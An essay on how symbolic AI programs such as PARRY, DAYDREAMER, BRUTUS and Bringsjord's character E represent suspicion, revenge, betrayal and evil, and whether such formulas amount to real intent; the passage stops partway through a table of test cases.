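# Malicious intent in logic-based artificial agents, and whether it is real intent

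## What it means to give a machine a harmful intention

A logic-based agent is a program that stores beliefs and desires as logical formulas and chooses its actions by deriving further formulas from them. Since the 1970s, a few artificial intelligence researchers have used such programs to represent suspicion, revenge, betrayal, lying and evil. The best known example is E, a character that Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and philosopher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, first built with his team in 2005 to fit a formal definition of an evil person.

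Such programs raise a technical question, how to write an intention to harm so that a machine can act on it, and a philosophical one, whether what the programmer has written is an intention at all. Bringsjord has at times hinted that it might be. In the abstract of a talk from around 2009, available on the website of his group, the RAIR Lab, he introduces E and a second character, Arnie, as "intended to possibly instantiate" his definition, "and therefore to themselves possibly be evil". The abstract leaves room for a program that plays a villain to be one, though most people would think it no more a villain than an actor who plays Iago.

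### Intention and intentionality

A woman sees that the milk is nearly gone and decides to buy some after work. She believes that the carton is almost empty, hopes that the shop will still be open at six, and intends to buy milk. Only the last of these is an intention, but all three have *intentionality*, the philosophers' word for being about something, here the carton, the shop and the milk. Many readers have confused the two words because they look alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* distinguishes intending, a particular state of mind with a distinctive role in bringing about action, from aboutness, which beliefs, hopes, love and hatred also have.

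Intention also differs from desire. The philosopher Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of partial plans, which people fill in by further reasoning. Once the woman intends to buy milk, she stops weighing whether to do it and starts to settle details such as which shop to go to and whether she has her card. Merely wanting milk would settle none of these questions. An *intention* is a commitment to bring something about, which guides planning and action. Programmers adopted this idea in the belief-desire-intention model, a design for software agents that represents beliefs, desires and intentions separately. In this model, a desire becomes an intention when the agent commits to a plan for achieving it.

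Now suppose the woman writes "milk" on a note and sticks it to the fridge door. The note is about milk too, but only because she and her family read it that way. Philosophers call this *derived* intentionality, as opposed to the *original* intentionality of a state that is about something by itself. The distinction raises a problem for a program that contains the line `Intends(agent, Harm(rival))`. Anyone with access to the code can find the line, delete it and see whether the program stops plotting. That test may settle whether the program has something that works like an intention, but not whether the line is about harm by itself or only in the way that the note is about milk, because a programmer picked an English word. If the programmer had typed `Q7` instead of `Harm` throughout, the machine would have gone through the same steps.

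### From stored formulas to an action

The simplest artificial agent works from a lookup table. In an example from Bringsjord's *Is It Possible to Build Dramatically Compelling Interactive Digital Entertainment* (2001), in the style of Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, the sensor delivers the code 100, the table pairs 100 with "Blue", and the agent utters "Blue". A knowledge-based agent has a store of formulas instead. In each round, it turns its sensor input into a formula, adds it to the store, derives what it can, acts, and records the action as another formula.

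Take an agent with this rule in its store, where the arrow means "if … then" and ∧ means "and":

`Raining ∧ Wants(agent, Dry) → Takes(agent, Umbrella)`

The derivation then has three lines:

1. `Raining`
2. `Wants(agent, Dry)`
3. `Takes(agent, Umbrella)`

Line 1 comes from a rain sensor. Line 2 was in the store from the start. Line 3 follows from the other two and the rule by *modus ponens*, which lets one infer Q from P and "if P then Q". Separate code detects formulas that begin with `Takes` and moves the robot's arm.

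If line 2 held a wish to hurt a rival, and the program had a rule to match, modus ponens would derive a harmful act in the same way. Since the machinery is the same, the malice of such a program has to lie in the content of its formulas. The umbrella agent also has no intention in the full sense, because it goes straight from a want to an act. That is enough for a job with one step, but a betrayal takes several (win the victim's trust, wait, tell the lie). For that, the programmer needs a formula that stays in the store while the agent works out the steps, which is the purpose of `Intends`.

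Derivations can also produce facts that nobody typed in. The textbook's wumpus world is a grid of squares with gold, pits and a monster, the wumpus, whose stench reaches the neighbouring squares. Bringsjord describes a case where the agent detects a stench in column 1, row 2. The agent uses a stored formula to derive a list of squares where the wumpus could be. Other stored facts rule out all but one, and the agent adds to its store that the wumpus is in column 1, row 3.

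A *theorem prover* is a program that searches for a derivation of a given formula from given premises. With the rain, the wish and the rule as premises, it returns the three lines above as a derivation of `Takes(agent, Umbrella)` but finds none for `Takes(agent, Sunhat)`. The search can be slow when the store holds thousands of formulas, and in richer logics it may run forever if no derivation exists.

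The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* traces the practice of storing facts apart from procedures to expert systems. MYCIN, an early program that reasoned about bacterial infections, consisted entirely of procedural rules and had no separate description of the organisms. Later systems kept one copy of each general fact for many uses, which let them explain their conclusions. This is very useful for a character in a story, because when a player asks the agent why it took the umbrella, it can print lines 1 and 2.

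However, much of the work in this tradition does not involve running a theorem prover. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that researchers should write a reasoning problem in logic to understand it, whatever code they use afterwards. So a researcher who publishes a formula for revenge may have clarified what revenge is without building an agent that takes revenge.

### Formulas about minds

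The umbrella agent can ignore what anyone else thinks. A liar cannot. Suppose that a character knows a door to be locked and wants a visitor to think otherwise. A programmer might write (with ¬ for "not"):

`Believes(liar, Locked)`

`Intends(liar, Believes(visitor, ¬Locked))`

`Believes`, `Intends` and the `Wants` in the umbrella rule are *modal operators*, symbols placed before a formula to say that an agent believes, knows, desires or intends it. They can be nested, as they are here, where the liar intends the visitor to believe something. `Believes(visitor, ¬Locked)` can be true even though `¬Locked` is false, and the liar is trying to bring about this false belief.

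Ordinary logic handles sentences about beliefs and intentions badly because it lets anyone swap two names for the same thing. Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same planet, but a person who doesn't know this can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is. This example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intentionality, goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege. Similarly, a cook who intends to serve the soup in the pot, not knowing it is poisoned, does not intend to serve poisoned soup. A logic that allowed the swap would wrongly classify her as a murderer. In 2001, Bringsjord criticized the textbook agents for staying within logic that allows such swaps, which he thought too limited for the abstract reasoning of persons.

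### Causing harm, foreseeing it, using it, wanting it

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham used a single killing to illustrate all the relevant variations in what a killer might have had in mind. Sir Walter Tyrrel, hunting stags with King William II of England, shot an arrow that killed the king.

If the archer never thought of the king's death, or saw no danger of it, he caused the death without intending it in any sense. He may instead have aimed at a stag, seen the king riding the same way, judged the arrow as likely to kill one as the other, and shot anyway. Bentham calls such a death "obliquely" intentional. The usual term today is a *side effect*, an outcome that the agent foresees but does not aim at. If the archer shot the king in order to plunder the body, he intended the death as a means. If he hated the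 king and shot him for the pleasure of destroying him, he wanted the death for its own sake.

Bentham distinguishes an aim from a side effect by asking whether the prospect of the king's death was one of the causes that led Tyrrel to shoot. It was if Tyrrel shot out of hatred or to rob the king, but not if he was aiming at the stag. Bentham distinguishes the robber from the hater by asking whether the prospect of the death would have been enough to move him even if nothing further had come of it. A robber who knew beforehand that the king had nothing on him worth taking would have no reason to shoot, but a hater still would.

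A *harmful intention* is an intention to harm another, either as an end or as a means. A *malicious intention* is a harmful intention in which the agent wants the harm for its own sake. Tyrrel the robber and Tyrrel the hater both have harmful intentions, but only the hater's is malicious. Calling an intention harmful does not imply that it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes a dentist who apologises as she probes a patient's mouth and asks to be told where it hurts. She intends the pain as a means of finding the trouble, without malice.

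The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers trace to Thomas Aquinas, holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The standard example compares a terror bomber, who kills civilians to break the enemy's resolve, with a tactical bomber, who attacks a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. If the deaths are equal in number and equally certain, the damage can't distinguish the two bombers, because the difference lies in their plans. In a program, that difference would have to lie in the formulas and in how they affect its choice of action.

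In everyday language, a person can do something intentionally without intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of a man whose job is to pump water into a house's cistern, and who keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. Most people would say he poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires their harm. People also more readily call a result intentional when they morally disapprove of it, according to psychological research by Joshua Knobe that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on double effect reports. An audience that watches a computer villain do something dreadful is probably open to the same bias, so its impression that the villain "meant it" is weak evidence of intent.

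Careful wording also does not remove what philosophers call the problem of closeness. A man pushes a bystander in front of a runaway trolley to save five people further down the track. He could claim that he intended only to put a heavy body in the way and that the death was a side effect. Hardly anyone accepts this, but philosophers have not agreed on a rule for when a harm is so close to the means that the agent must intend it too. A programmer who writes an artificial agent's intention as a formula therefore has to decide case by case whether the intention includes the harm.

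Malice also differs from evil, and a program that fits one philosopher's definition of evil may not fit another's. Some of the accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* require something like malice. Hillel Steiner holds that evil acts are wrong acts that give pleasure to the person who does them, and Phillip Cole describes evildoers as seeking the destruction of others for its own sake. For Todd Calder, it is enough that the agent desires a victim's significant harm for an unworthy goal, so Tyrrel the robber could qualify. Claudia Card leaves specific motives out of her definition.

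### Why researchers build such models

Many of the reasons for giving a machine a harmful intention come from fiction. Bringsjord opens his 2001 paper by complaining that no computer game had the dramatic power of *Hamlet*. He says this is partly because a story-managing machine could use themes such as betrayal, revenge and self-deception only if someone had first represented them rigorously. The digital-culture scholar Jill Walker Rettberg, who heard him speak at her department, reports that he wanted to simulate an evil character because so many stories have evil in them. Bringsjord wanted characters that act from a system of beliefs, and she contrasts this plan with the chat programs of the time, which had a canned reply for each trigger word, such as naming a favourite band when someone mentioned music.

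The same work drew interest from intelligence agencies, which wanted better ways to analyse information about possible terrorists. In Scientific American's *Are You Evil?*, Barry Smith, a philosopher and ontologist at the State University of New York at Buffalo, argues that intelligence analysis needs "more accurate representations of people", and a model that leaves out hostile motives would be of little use for that.

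Another strand concerns theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to others. *Bringing Second Life To Life* (2008), a press release from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, announces characters for online virtual worlds that reason about other people's beliefs and will be able to "predict and manipulate the behavior of even human players". Deception is a natural exercise for such a character because a liar has to keep track of what the victim believes.

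Machine ethics, the attempt to build programs that follow moral rules, needs the same vocabulary. A program that follows the doctrine of double effect must distinguish intended harm from harm that is only foreseen, so its designers need a way to write down both. Bringsjord told Scientific American that he would not release E, even into a virtual world, without a set of ethics in the software as a safeguard.

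Two objections apply to all of these programs. One is that a program only follows rules that someone wrote, so any malice belongs to that person. The other is that the program's symbols mean nothing to it, so it cannot intend anything, including harm.

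## Early programs that modelled suspicion, revenge and betrayal

*Artificial Paranoia* (Colby, Weber and Hilf, 1971) describes a program, later known as PARRY, that plays a psychiatric patient who sees harmful intentions in the people he talks to. The patient has no plan to harm anyone, but Colby's team had to decide which words count as signs of malice and what the program should do when it finds them. Two later programs have characters who intend harm themselves. DAYDREAMER generates fantasies of revenge, and BRUTUS writes stories in which one character betrays another.

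### PARRY's search for malice

The patient is a single man of 28 who works in a post office and lives alone. He is touchy about his looks, his family, his religion, his education and sex. He bets on horses, and a few months ago he beat up a bookmaker who had not paid him. Afterwards it occurred to him that bookmakers pay protection money to the underworld, so this one might have him injured or killed. PARRY has a weak and a strong version. In the strong version, the patient also has connected delusions about the Mafia, for example that its members spy on him and want to frame him. The program stores all this as data, mostly as ready-made sentences.

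An interviewer types a remark, and the program searches it for malice. Colby and his team define malevolence as psychological harm or physical threat. Psychological harm means trying to humiliate the patient or to control him, and a physical threat means attacking him or getting someone else to do it. In practice the program looks for words, in a fixed order:

1. A suggestion that the patient is mentally ill.
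2. A mention of the Mafia or of related ideas such as killing.
3. A sensitive subject, such as his appearance.
4. A "flare", which is a topic that leads towards the Mafia by steps, as bookmakers lead to gangsters.
5. A remark about how the interviewer and the patient feel about each other, or an apology or a threat.

What it finds changes three numbers, which stand for fear, anger and mistrust. Physical threats raise fear and psychological harm raises anger. Both run from 0 to 20 and rise by the same formula, here for fear:

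`new fear = old fear + r × (20 − old fear)`

The program sets the fraction *r* according to the kind of remark. If *r* is 0.25, for example, a threat raises fear by 5 points when the patient is calm (0.25 × 20) but by only 2 points when his fear is at 12 (0.25 × 8). After each exchange, anger falls by 1 point and fear by 0.3. Mistrust rises whenever fear or anger does, then falls by only 0.05 per exchange, towards a floor that rises with each new scare or insult. A patient whom the interviewer has upset once therefore ends the interview more distrustful than he began it. Colby and colleagues admit that they chose the numbers somewhat arbitrarily.

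The program then uses these numbers to help select its reply. When fear is high, it answers questions by asking about the interviewer's motives, and in extreme cases it ends the interview. When anger is high and fear is not, it ignores the question and prints something hostile. A compliment usually calms the patient, but above a certain level of mistrust it makes him angrier, as if he thought the interviewer was trying to pacify him.

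In one published interview, the program's fear level is already high when the interviewer suggests that the patient may be paranoid about the Mafia. The program classifies this as both an insult and an attempt at control, raises its anger and fear levels, and prints "You want to keep me in the hospital". The interviewer replies that the mentally ill should be in hospital, and the program prints an accusation that he is planning to give electric shocks. When he denies it, the program prints "Bye" and accepts no more English input.

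That accusation attributes a harmful intention to the interviewer. The program printed it as a prepared sentence because some words had matched and some numbers were high enough, not because it had derived it from a formula like `Intends(doctor, Harm(patient))`. PARRY is rule-based rather than logic-based, and in 1971 nothing in it guided its replies the way an intention guides a plan. Faught, Colby and Parkison (1974) describe a later model of paranoia that chooses intentions to serve its interests and then derives its actions from those intentions.

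A program that works by spotting words often fails to understand a question. Simulating paranoia hid this weakness well, since a patient with one obsession can plausibly ignore what people ask him. When PARRY recognises nothing in a remark, it often prints the next sentence of a story that leads to the Mafia. In another interview, PARRY declines to talk about the Mafia, and the interviewer answers that this is fine with him. PARRY replies, "That means to me you are in with the others". Colby and his team explain that its fear and mistrust were high and that it had found no significant concept in the remark. PARRY therefore accused the interviewer of belonging to a conspiracy without having detected any malice in what he said.

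### Could psychiatrists tell PARRY from a patient?

By the time of the 1971 paper, 25 psychiatrists had interviewed PARRY. Twenty-three judged it paranoid, and the other two thought it brain-damaged because its language was so poor. Colby's team considered this test too informal and later ran stricter ones.

*Validation* (1974), a draft chapter from Colby's project, describes a study in which eight psychiatrists interviewed both a real paranoid patient and PARRY by teletype. The interviewers rated every reply for paranoia from 0 to 9, and another 33 psychiatrists rated the transcripts. The interviewers learned only afterwards that one of their patients might have been a program. The study used only three human patients, one of whom took part six times. Sylvia Weber, one of PARRY's builders, helped the program by retyping the psychiatrists' questions when they contained spelling mistakes.

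The interviewers also explained their ratings aloud, and one psychiatrist probably read a motive into a reply that PARRY gave because its search for keywords had failed. He asked whether the patient had been actively trying to avoid the underworld, and PARRY printed "No one has any power over gangsters". He noticed that this did not follow from his question, and said the patient might have become so defensive about the underworld that he had decided not to answer directly. In the 1971 paper, Colby and his team explain the same sentence, in a different interview, as a default that PARRY uses when it can't understand the question.

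Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients ...*, asked a new group of judges to say which patient was the machine, which the earlier judges had not had to do. They sent pairs of interviews, in which the same psychiatrist had talked to a patient and to PARRY, to 100 psychiatrists picked at random from a professional directory, and told them that one of the two interviews was with a computer. They then repeated the test with 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery, in case psychiatrists knew too little about programs to spot one.

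| Judges | Replied | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | 41 | 21 (51%) | 20 (49%) |
| Computer scientists | 67 | 32 (48%) | 35 (52%) |

Neither group did noticeably better than the 50 percent expected by chance. Colby and Hilf concluded that experts could not distinguish the program from a patient.

That conclusion is a little strong for 41 replies. By Colby and Hilf's own calculation, the result is compatible with between about 36 percent and about two thirds of all psychiatrists choosing correctly, so the test could have missed a modest ability to spot the program. The judges also could not ask questions themselves, and the psychiatrists who did ask them did not know they were talking to a machine, so they had no reason to set traps for it. Colby and Hilf concede that PARRY would fail if people who knew both psychiatry and computing conducted the interviews.

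Being compared with paranoid patients also helped PARRY pass as human. In one pair of transcripts, the human patient says that the Hell's Angels have a contract out on his life and that he wants a war with guns and knives. PARRY complains that people stare at it and that there is crooked gambling at the racetrack. A reader who knows only that one of the two is a computer could easily pick the wrong one. But the comparison measures only how well PARRY imitates a suspicious man in a typed conversation, which it could do without suspecting anybody.

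### A revenge fantasy, rule by rule

Anger changes the tone of PARRY's next few replies. In DAYDREAMER, which Erik Mueller and Michael Dyer built at the University of California, Los Angeles, anger instead creates a goal, and the program looks for a way to reach it.

Mueller and Dyer (1985), in *Towards a computational theory of human daydreaming*, wanted to explain what daydreams are for. Their program stores memories of past episodes, rules for planning, and personal goals ranked by importance, such as love, food and self-esteem. It also has what they call control goals, which steer its daydreams and mostly serve to change its emotional state. These include rationalising a failure, working out how the failure could have gone differently, and taking revenge.

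In *DAYDREAMER goal-based agent*, his notes to the released code, Mueller shows how the program chooses which goal to work on. Each active goal has a number for its motivation. In his example, finding a lover has 0.9 and being entertained has 0.6, but the love goal is on hold, so the program works on entertainment and derives the subgoal of seeing a film.

Mueller and Dyer took their main example from reports of real daydreams, which they edited into one story. A man goes to the cinema and finds himself near an actress he has long admired. They talk, and he is embarrassed because he doesn't know who directed the film. He asks her for a drink afterwards and she says she has other plans. In a run of the program from June 1985, the actress is Debra Winger. The program asks her out, and the user types in that she refuses. These are the main steps from there to revenge:

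1. The goal of going out with her has failed. A rule says that if one of the program's own goals fails, it should activate a negative emotion. It prints "I feel displeased."
2. Another rule says that a negative emotion from a failure activates the goal of rationalising it. The program imagines that she had accepted, follows her to Paris for a film and loses its job. Since success would have led to something worse, it lowers the emotion and reports feeling only "a bit displeased".
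3. A third rule says that if a person caused the failure, the program should activate anger towards that person. It prints "I am angry at Debra."
4. A negative emotion directed at a person activates the goal of gaining revenge.
5. The program plans for this goal. It wants Debra to like it, studies to be an actor, and then tells her that it doesn't want to go out with her. It prints "I feel pleased."

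The rule in step 3 requires only that somebody caused the failure, not that the person meant harm or did anything wrong. Debra Winger turned down a stranger, and any disappointment she caused him was at most a side effect of wanting to spend the evening differently. The rule treats her as it would treat someone who had set out to humiliate him. Plenty of people do react like this, so the rule may be psychologically realistic, but it is incomplete as an account of revenge because people usually take revenge for what they see as a wrong.

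The plan in step 5 includes harm by design. Rejection would hurt her only if she wanted him, so the program first has to make her want him. Mueller and Dyer describe such plans with a "plot unit", an abstract pattern of good and bad outcomes in a story. In the pattern for retaliation, A benefits by harming B, who had earlier harmed A. The harm to B must therefore be a means or an end rather than a side effect.

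Whether it counts as malicious is harder to say. Mueller and Dyer included revenge as a goal because, they write, its purpose is to replace a bad emotion with a good one. But the program adds revenge itself to its memory and plans for it, and the pleasure comes afterwards, so it doesn't plan the harm as a way to feel better. Bentham's hater also took pleasure in destroying the king, and his intention was still malicious.

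The 1985 paper also explains how the program might adapt one revenge fantasy to create another. Suppose the program once failed to get a job and imagined becoming president of a large company and turning the interviewer away when he came to ask for work. It stores this fantasy under retaliation and rejection, and retrieves it by those labels when the actress refuses. It then replaces the interviewer with the actress and the company president with a film director, who tells her that he can't use her in his next film. This would go beyond following a script, because nobody would have written a revenge plan for actresses. However, the paper does not list this daydream among those running in June 1985, and Mueller and Dyer planned further work on analogy.

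It is also unclear whether a daydream contains an intention at all. The traces use the word `INTENDS` to label the link between a goal and the plan or subgoal that serves it. This captures the means-end side of intention that Bratman described, but not the commitment. For revenge daydreams, the program relaxes its standards of realism so that it can imagine becoming a film star in a single step. It also takes no real actions in daydreaming mode. A daydream can still change what the program does later. At the next meeting in the published run, it asks Debra for her telephone number, which it learned to do by imagining how it could have avoided the failure. The revenge fantasy, however, has no visible effect on its behaviour.

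### Two versions of betrayal

BRUTUS writes stories in which a character carries out his plan. Bringsjord and the computer scientist David Ferrucci described it in their book *Artificial Intelligence and Literary Creativity* (2000). Their theme was betrayal, and they wanted a precise, "mathematized" account of it. They wrote the program in FLEX, an extension of the logic-programming language Prolog, and thought of generating a story as proving a theorem.

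Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 7.3*, went through the code that the book prints. Noah Wardrip-Fruin studies digital media, and he wanted to know what the program does when it writes a story. He found two representations of betrayal in the book. The one that Bringsjord and Ferrucci present as their formal account has these conditions:

- The betrayer has a goal, which the code names `Evil`, and a plan for reaching it, named `EvilPlan`.
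- The plan includes saying something.
- The plan includes thwarting something.
- What the thwarting prevents is a goal of the betrayed.
- The betrayer's lie expresses support for that same goal.
- The betrayed is a person who has the goal.
- The betrayed believes the lie.

The names `Evil` and `EvilPlan` do no more work here than `Harm` would in place of `Q7`. The substance lies in how the conditions fit together. The betrayer plans to prevent the very thing he promises to support, so the harm belongs to his plan and he can't claim that he merely foresaw it. A friend who promises sincerely and changes his mind a year later doesn't satisfy the definition, although many people would say that he betrayed you. The code also has a small gap. It requires the plan to include an act of saying and requires the betrayed to believe a lie, but no line states that the lie is what the betrayer says. A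 reader fills this in without noticing. (Later researchers gave lying itself a formal definition.)

BRUTUS.1, the program that Bringsjord and Ferrucci built, uses a frame (a list of slots to fill) instead of this definition. The slots are a betrayer, a betrayed person, a goal for each of them, a lie, a location and an evil action.

| Condition | Formal definition | Frame in BRUTUS.1 |
|---|---|---|
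| The betrayer has a goal | Required | A slot |
| The betrayer has an evil plan for reaching it | Required | Dropped |
| The plan includes saying something | Required | Dropped |
| The plan includes thwarting the other person's goal | Required | Dropped; there is a slot for an "evil action", with no stated link to that goal |
| The lie expresses support for the other person's goal | Required | Dropped; any statement can fill the slot for the lie |
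| The betrayed person has a goal | Required | A slot |
| The betrayed person believes the lie | Required | Dropped |
| The events have a location | Absent | A slot |

The frame leaves out most of what made the formal definition one of betrayal, including the requirement that the victim believe what she was told. Suppose a man falsely tells his neighbour that the bus is late, and later that day breaks her window. She never believed him, and he had no plan. If he wanted a quiet afternoon and she wanted to repaint her kitchen, the two of them can still fill every slot in the frame. The frame also has no nested states of mind, such as a belief that one person wants another to have.

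### From Hart's plan to the printed sentence

The best-known BRUTUS story is about Dave Striver, a doctoral student, and Edward Hart, a professor on his thesis committee. Hart promises to sign Striver's thesis and then refuses at the defence, so Striver fails.

Before the program can tell this story, someone has to write an entry for Hart. The entry contains a goal with a plan of two actions, `lie101` and `refuse_to_sign101`, and a test for success, which is that Striver's defence has the status "failed". It gives no further purpose for the failure, such as getting Striver's funding. By the standard of Tyrrel the hater, the intention in the entry is malicious, because Striver's failure is the plan's ultimate goal. But Bringsjord and Ferrucci wrote that goal in by hand, whereas DAYDREAMER at least produced its revenge goal from a refusal and some rules that applied to anyone.

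They also wrote the defence as an event. Its entry lists the University of Rome as the place, Striver as the candidate, and Hart and three others as the committee. Each action has a version specific to the character who will perform it.

The program then works through the following stages:

1. It searches its stored data for two characters who fit the theme of betrayal. Hart already has a goal, a lie and an evil action, and Striver already takes part in the right events.
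2. It runs what Bringsjord and Ferrucci call a simulation. Each character tries to carry out his plan, and each action waits for its preconditions. Hart's refusal presumably waits until the defence is under way.
3. It arranges the results with a story grammar, a set of rules that break a story into parts and the parts into sentences. The simplified grammar in the book starts with the setting. It continues with the victim's goal, the promise, the betrayer's goal and the evil action, and ends with the victim's state.
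4. Further grammars turn each part into English.

In the short version of the story, the program words the victim's goal as "Dave wanted to graduate." After the promise, it words the betrayer's goal as "Prof. Hart actually intends to thwart Dave's plans to graduate." Hart then refuses to sign, and the story ends with "Dave was crushed." The grammar uses the same kind of element for both goals, a sentence about a character's personal goal. Its rules don't distinguish intending from wanting, so the choice of "intends" for Hart and "wanted" for Dave is only a matter of wording.

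A longer, more polished version ends with Hart in his office, saddened by Striver's failure and wondering how he could help. He has deceived himself about what he did. Wardrip-Fruin points out that a betrayer must therefore be able to carry out an evil plan without being aware of it. The formal definition allows this, since none of its conditions requires the betrayer to believe anything about his own plan.

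### What the definition contributed

BRUTUS attracted a lot of press attention, partly because of a contest on a website run by Dan Hurley. Visitors read five stories, one by BRUTUS.1 and four by people. Hurley and his staff had chosen the human stories from entries by 390 contributors, who had a month to write them. Bringsjord said the program produced its story in seconds. According to the New York Times coverage that Wardrip-Fruin cites, only 25 percent of the 2,000 voters picked out the computer's story.

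With five stories to choose from, guessing would have produced about 400 correct votes, or 20 percent, but about 500 people chose correctly. If they all voted once and independently, a difference that large is very unlikely to be luck, so the voters were slightly better than chance at spotting the machine. The result is still impressive for 1999 if the program wrote the story. However, Bringsjord and Ferrucci wrote Hart, Striver, the defence and the grammars themselves, which took far longer than a few seconds.

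Wardrip-Fruin goes further and argues that the formal account of betrayal is the one component the story doesn't need. People wrote the characters, events and language separately, and the program uses the account only to find a match among items already in its store. Picking a character at random would work just as well, because the entries for that character's events already name everyone else involved. Wardrip-Fruin compares the project to a literary hoax, but suspects that it also fooled the people who created it.

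This seems right about BRUTUS.1, although it depends on the program having so little data. If the data had contained hundreds of characters with varied goals and lies, a good definition would have helped distinguish betrayals from quarrels and broken appointments. Even then, the program would have used the thin frame to sort them, and the results would have been poor. Bringsjord and Ferrucci promised that future versions would create specific characters from general concepts, but according to Wardrip-Fruin they did not say how. McCarthy would probably have valued the definition anyway, as a way to understand betrayal.

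Bringsjord and Ferrucci believed that human literary creativity is beyond computation, and they never claimed that BRUTUS was creative. They wrote that they "strive to craft the appearance of creativity from suitably configured computation". BRUTUS can produce the line "Hart's eyes were like big bleeding suns" because Ferrucci marked "bleeding" as a bizarre modifier and wrote a pattern for bizarre comparisons. Bringsjord credits the sentence to Ferrucci's work rather than to any thinking by the program. The general objection that such programs only carry out what people wrote for them needs little argument in this case, because Bringsjord makes it himself.

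He later told Brown Alumni Magazine that AI enthusiasts "lose sight of how little machines do and how much people do". By then he had moved on from BRUTUS to designing virtual characters.

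## A formal definition of evil and the character E

In BRUTUS, `Evil` was only a label for the betrayer's goal. Within a few years, Bringsjord had set out to define evil itself. In *Toward a Formal Definition of Evil*, the abstract of his talk from around 2009, Bringsjord explains that computers are bad at English, and that none at the time could follow even the sentences people use with a toddler. He therefore needed a formal definition to give a machine the concept of "pure, unadulterated evil".

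### Three clauses

Scientific American reports the definition in ordinary English. A person is evil if all of the following are true:

1. The person planned to do something morally wrong, without prompting from anyone else.
2. The person tried to carry out the plan in the hope of causing considerable harm to others.
3. If the person were willing to analyse the reasons for wanting to do this, those reasons would either turn out to be incoherent or show that the person knew the act was wrong and regarded the harm as a good thing.

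Under this definition, the plan does not have to succeed. A man who tries to poison his neighbour but puts sugar in her tea by mistake is as evil as one who kills her.

The second clause excludes harm that is only a side effect. A factory owner who knows his fumes will make the neighbours ill, but would be glad if they stayed well, isn't hoping to harm anyone. But the clause doesn't require the person to want the harm for its own sake. Tyrrel the robber could satisfy it, because he needed the king dead in order to plunder the body.

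Bringsjord calls the third clause the most important. It covers two very different kinds of people. One knows that he is doing wrong and thinks the harm is good, which is close to malice. The other has reasons that don't withstand examination, and the clause sets no condition on what he knows or values.

### The debt to Peck

Bringsjord's definition of evil draws on the philosophers Joel Feinberg and J. Angelo Corlett and the psychologist Erich Fromm, but most of all on the psychiatrist M. Scott Peck's 1983 book *People of the Lie*. Scientific American doesn't say which clause came from whom. After reading Peck, Bringsjord thought it would be interesting to find "formal structures that define evil" and then create a purely evil character, as a novelist would.

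Peck had a different purpose, as the subtitle of his book, *The Hope for Healing Human Evil*, indicates. He warns readers that calling someone evil is a severe judgement and reminds them of Augustine's advice to hate the sin but love the sinner.

Peck's evil people deceive themselves to hide from their own conscience. In the blog post *A Strange Omission*, O'Malley, an admirer of the book, imitates parents who insist that nothing is wrong with them and that their son is the whole problem. She describes a fanatical resistance to self-examination. This resistance probably explains the odd "if" in the third clause. Someone who refuses to look at his reasons can't report them, so Bringsjord asks what the person would find if he were willing to look.

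### A sketch in logical notation

Neither Scientific American nor Bringsjord's abstract prints the definition in logical notation, and a published formal version is hard to find. The formulas below are only a sketch of how one might look, and they are not Bringsjord's own. An agent `a` is evil if there is an act `d` and a harm `h` to somebody else such that (with ∨ for "or"):

1. `Wrong(d) ∧ Plans(a, d) ∧ ¬Prompted(a, d)`
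2. `Tries(a, d) ∧ Hopes(a, h) ∧ Considerable(h)`
3. `Incoherent(Reasons(a, d)) ∨ (Knows(a, Wrong(d)) ∧ Believes(a, Good(h)))`

The group's later logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus, has some of the necessary vocabulary. *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (2018) lists the logic's operators for perception, belief, desire, intention and communication, and one for what an agent is obliged or forbidden to do. A programmer could use this last operator to express `Wrong`. Hope would be harder to express, but could perhaps be defined as a desire together with a belief that the harm is possible.

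The sketch leaves out the "if" of the third clause because, in ordinary logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. Anyone who refused to examine his reasons would therefore satisfy the clause automatically, even a kind but unreflective man. For human beings, the clause would need a stronger conditional about what would happen if they did examine their reasons. A program is easier to handle because its reasons can be the formulas from which it derived its act, and a researcher can read those whether or not the program is "willing".

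`Incoherent` is harder to define. In the strict sense, reasons are incoherent if they contradict each other. But in ordinary logic, every formula follows from a contradiction. If the umbrella agent's store contained both `Locked` and `¬Locked`, a theorem prover could derive both `Takes(agent, Umbrella)` and its negation on a dry day. The program would be broken, and it would be strange to treat that as part of what makes it evil. In a looser sense, reasons are incoherent if they don't support the act. That seems closer to what Peck saw in his patients, but the definition would then have to specify what counts as support.

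The predicates `Wrong` and `Good` also have no meaning until someone defines them. A formal definition of this kind shows how the parts of evil fit together, but it leaves most of the moral philosophy to the definitions of the individual predicates.

The psychiatrist Robert L. Simon considers a comprehensive definition of evil "an impossible task, a fool's errand". The philosopher Marcus Singer, who quotes him in an essay also called *The Concept of Evil*, disagrees and suspects that Simon has the wrong idea of what a definition is. Bringsjord could accept a modest version of Simon's point, since to build a character he needs only a set of conditions that is enough to make someone evil, even if other people are evil in other ways.

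### Five test cases

As a general definition, though, the three clauses give some surprising results.

| Case | Unprompted plan to do wrong | Hope of considerable harm | Incoherent reasons, or known wrong and harm seen as good | Evil? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sadist who tortures a stranger | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| A hired killer | No | Yes, as a means | Doubtful | No |
| A self-deceived parent | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, incoherent | Doubtful |
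| A bystander who enjoys suffering | No | Perhaps, but he tries nothing | Doubtful | No |
| A fanatic with a consistent creed | Yes | Yes | No | No |

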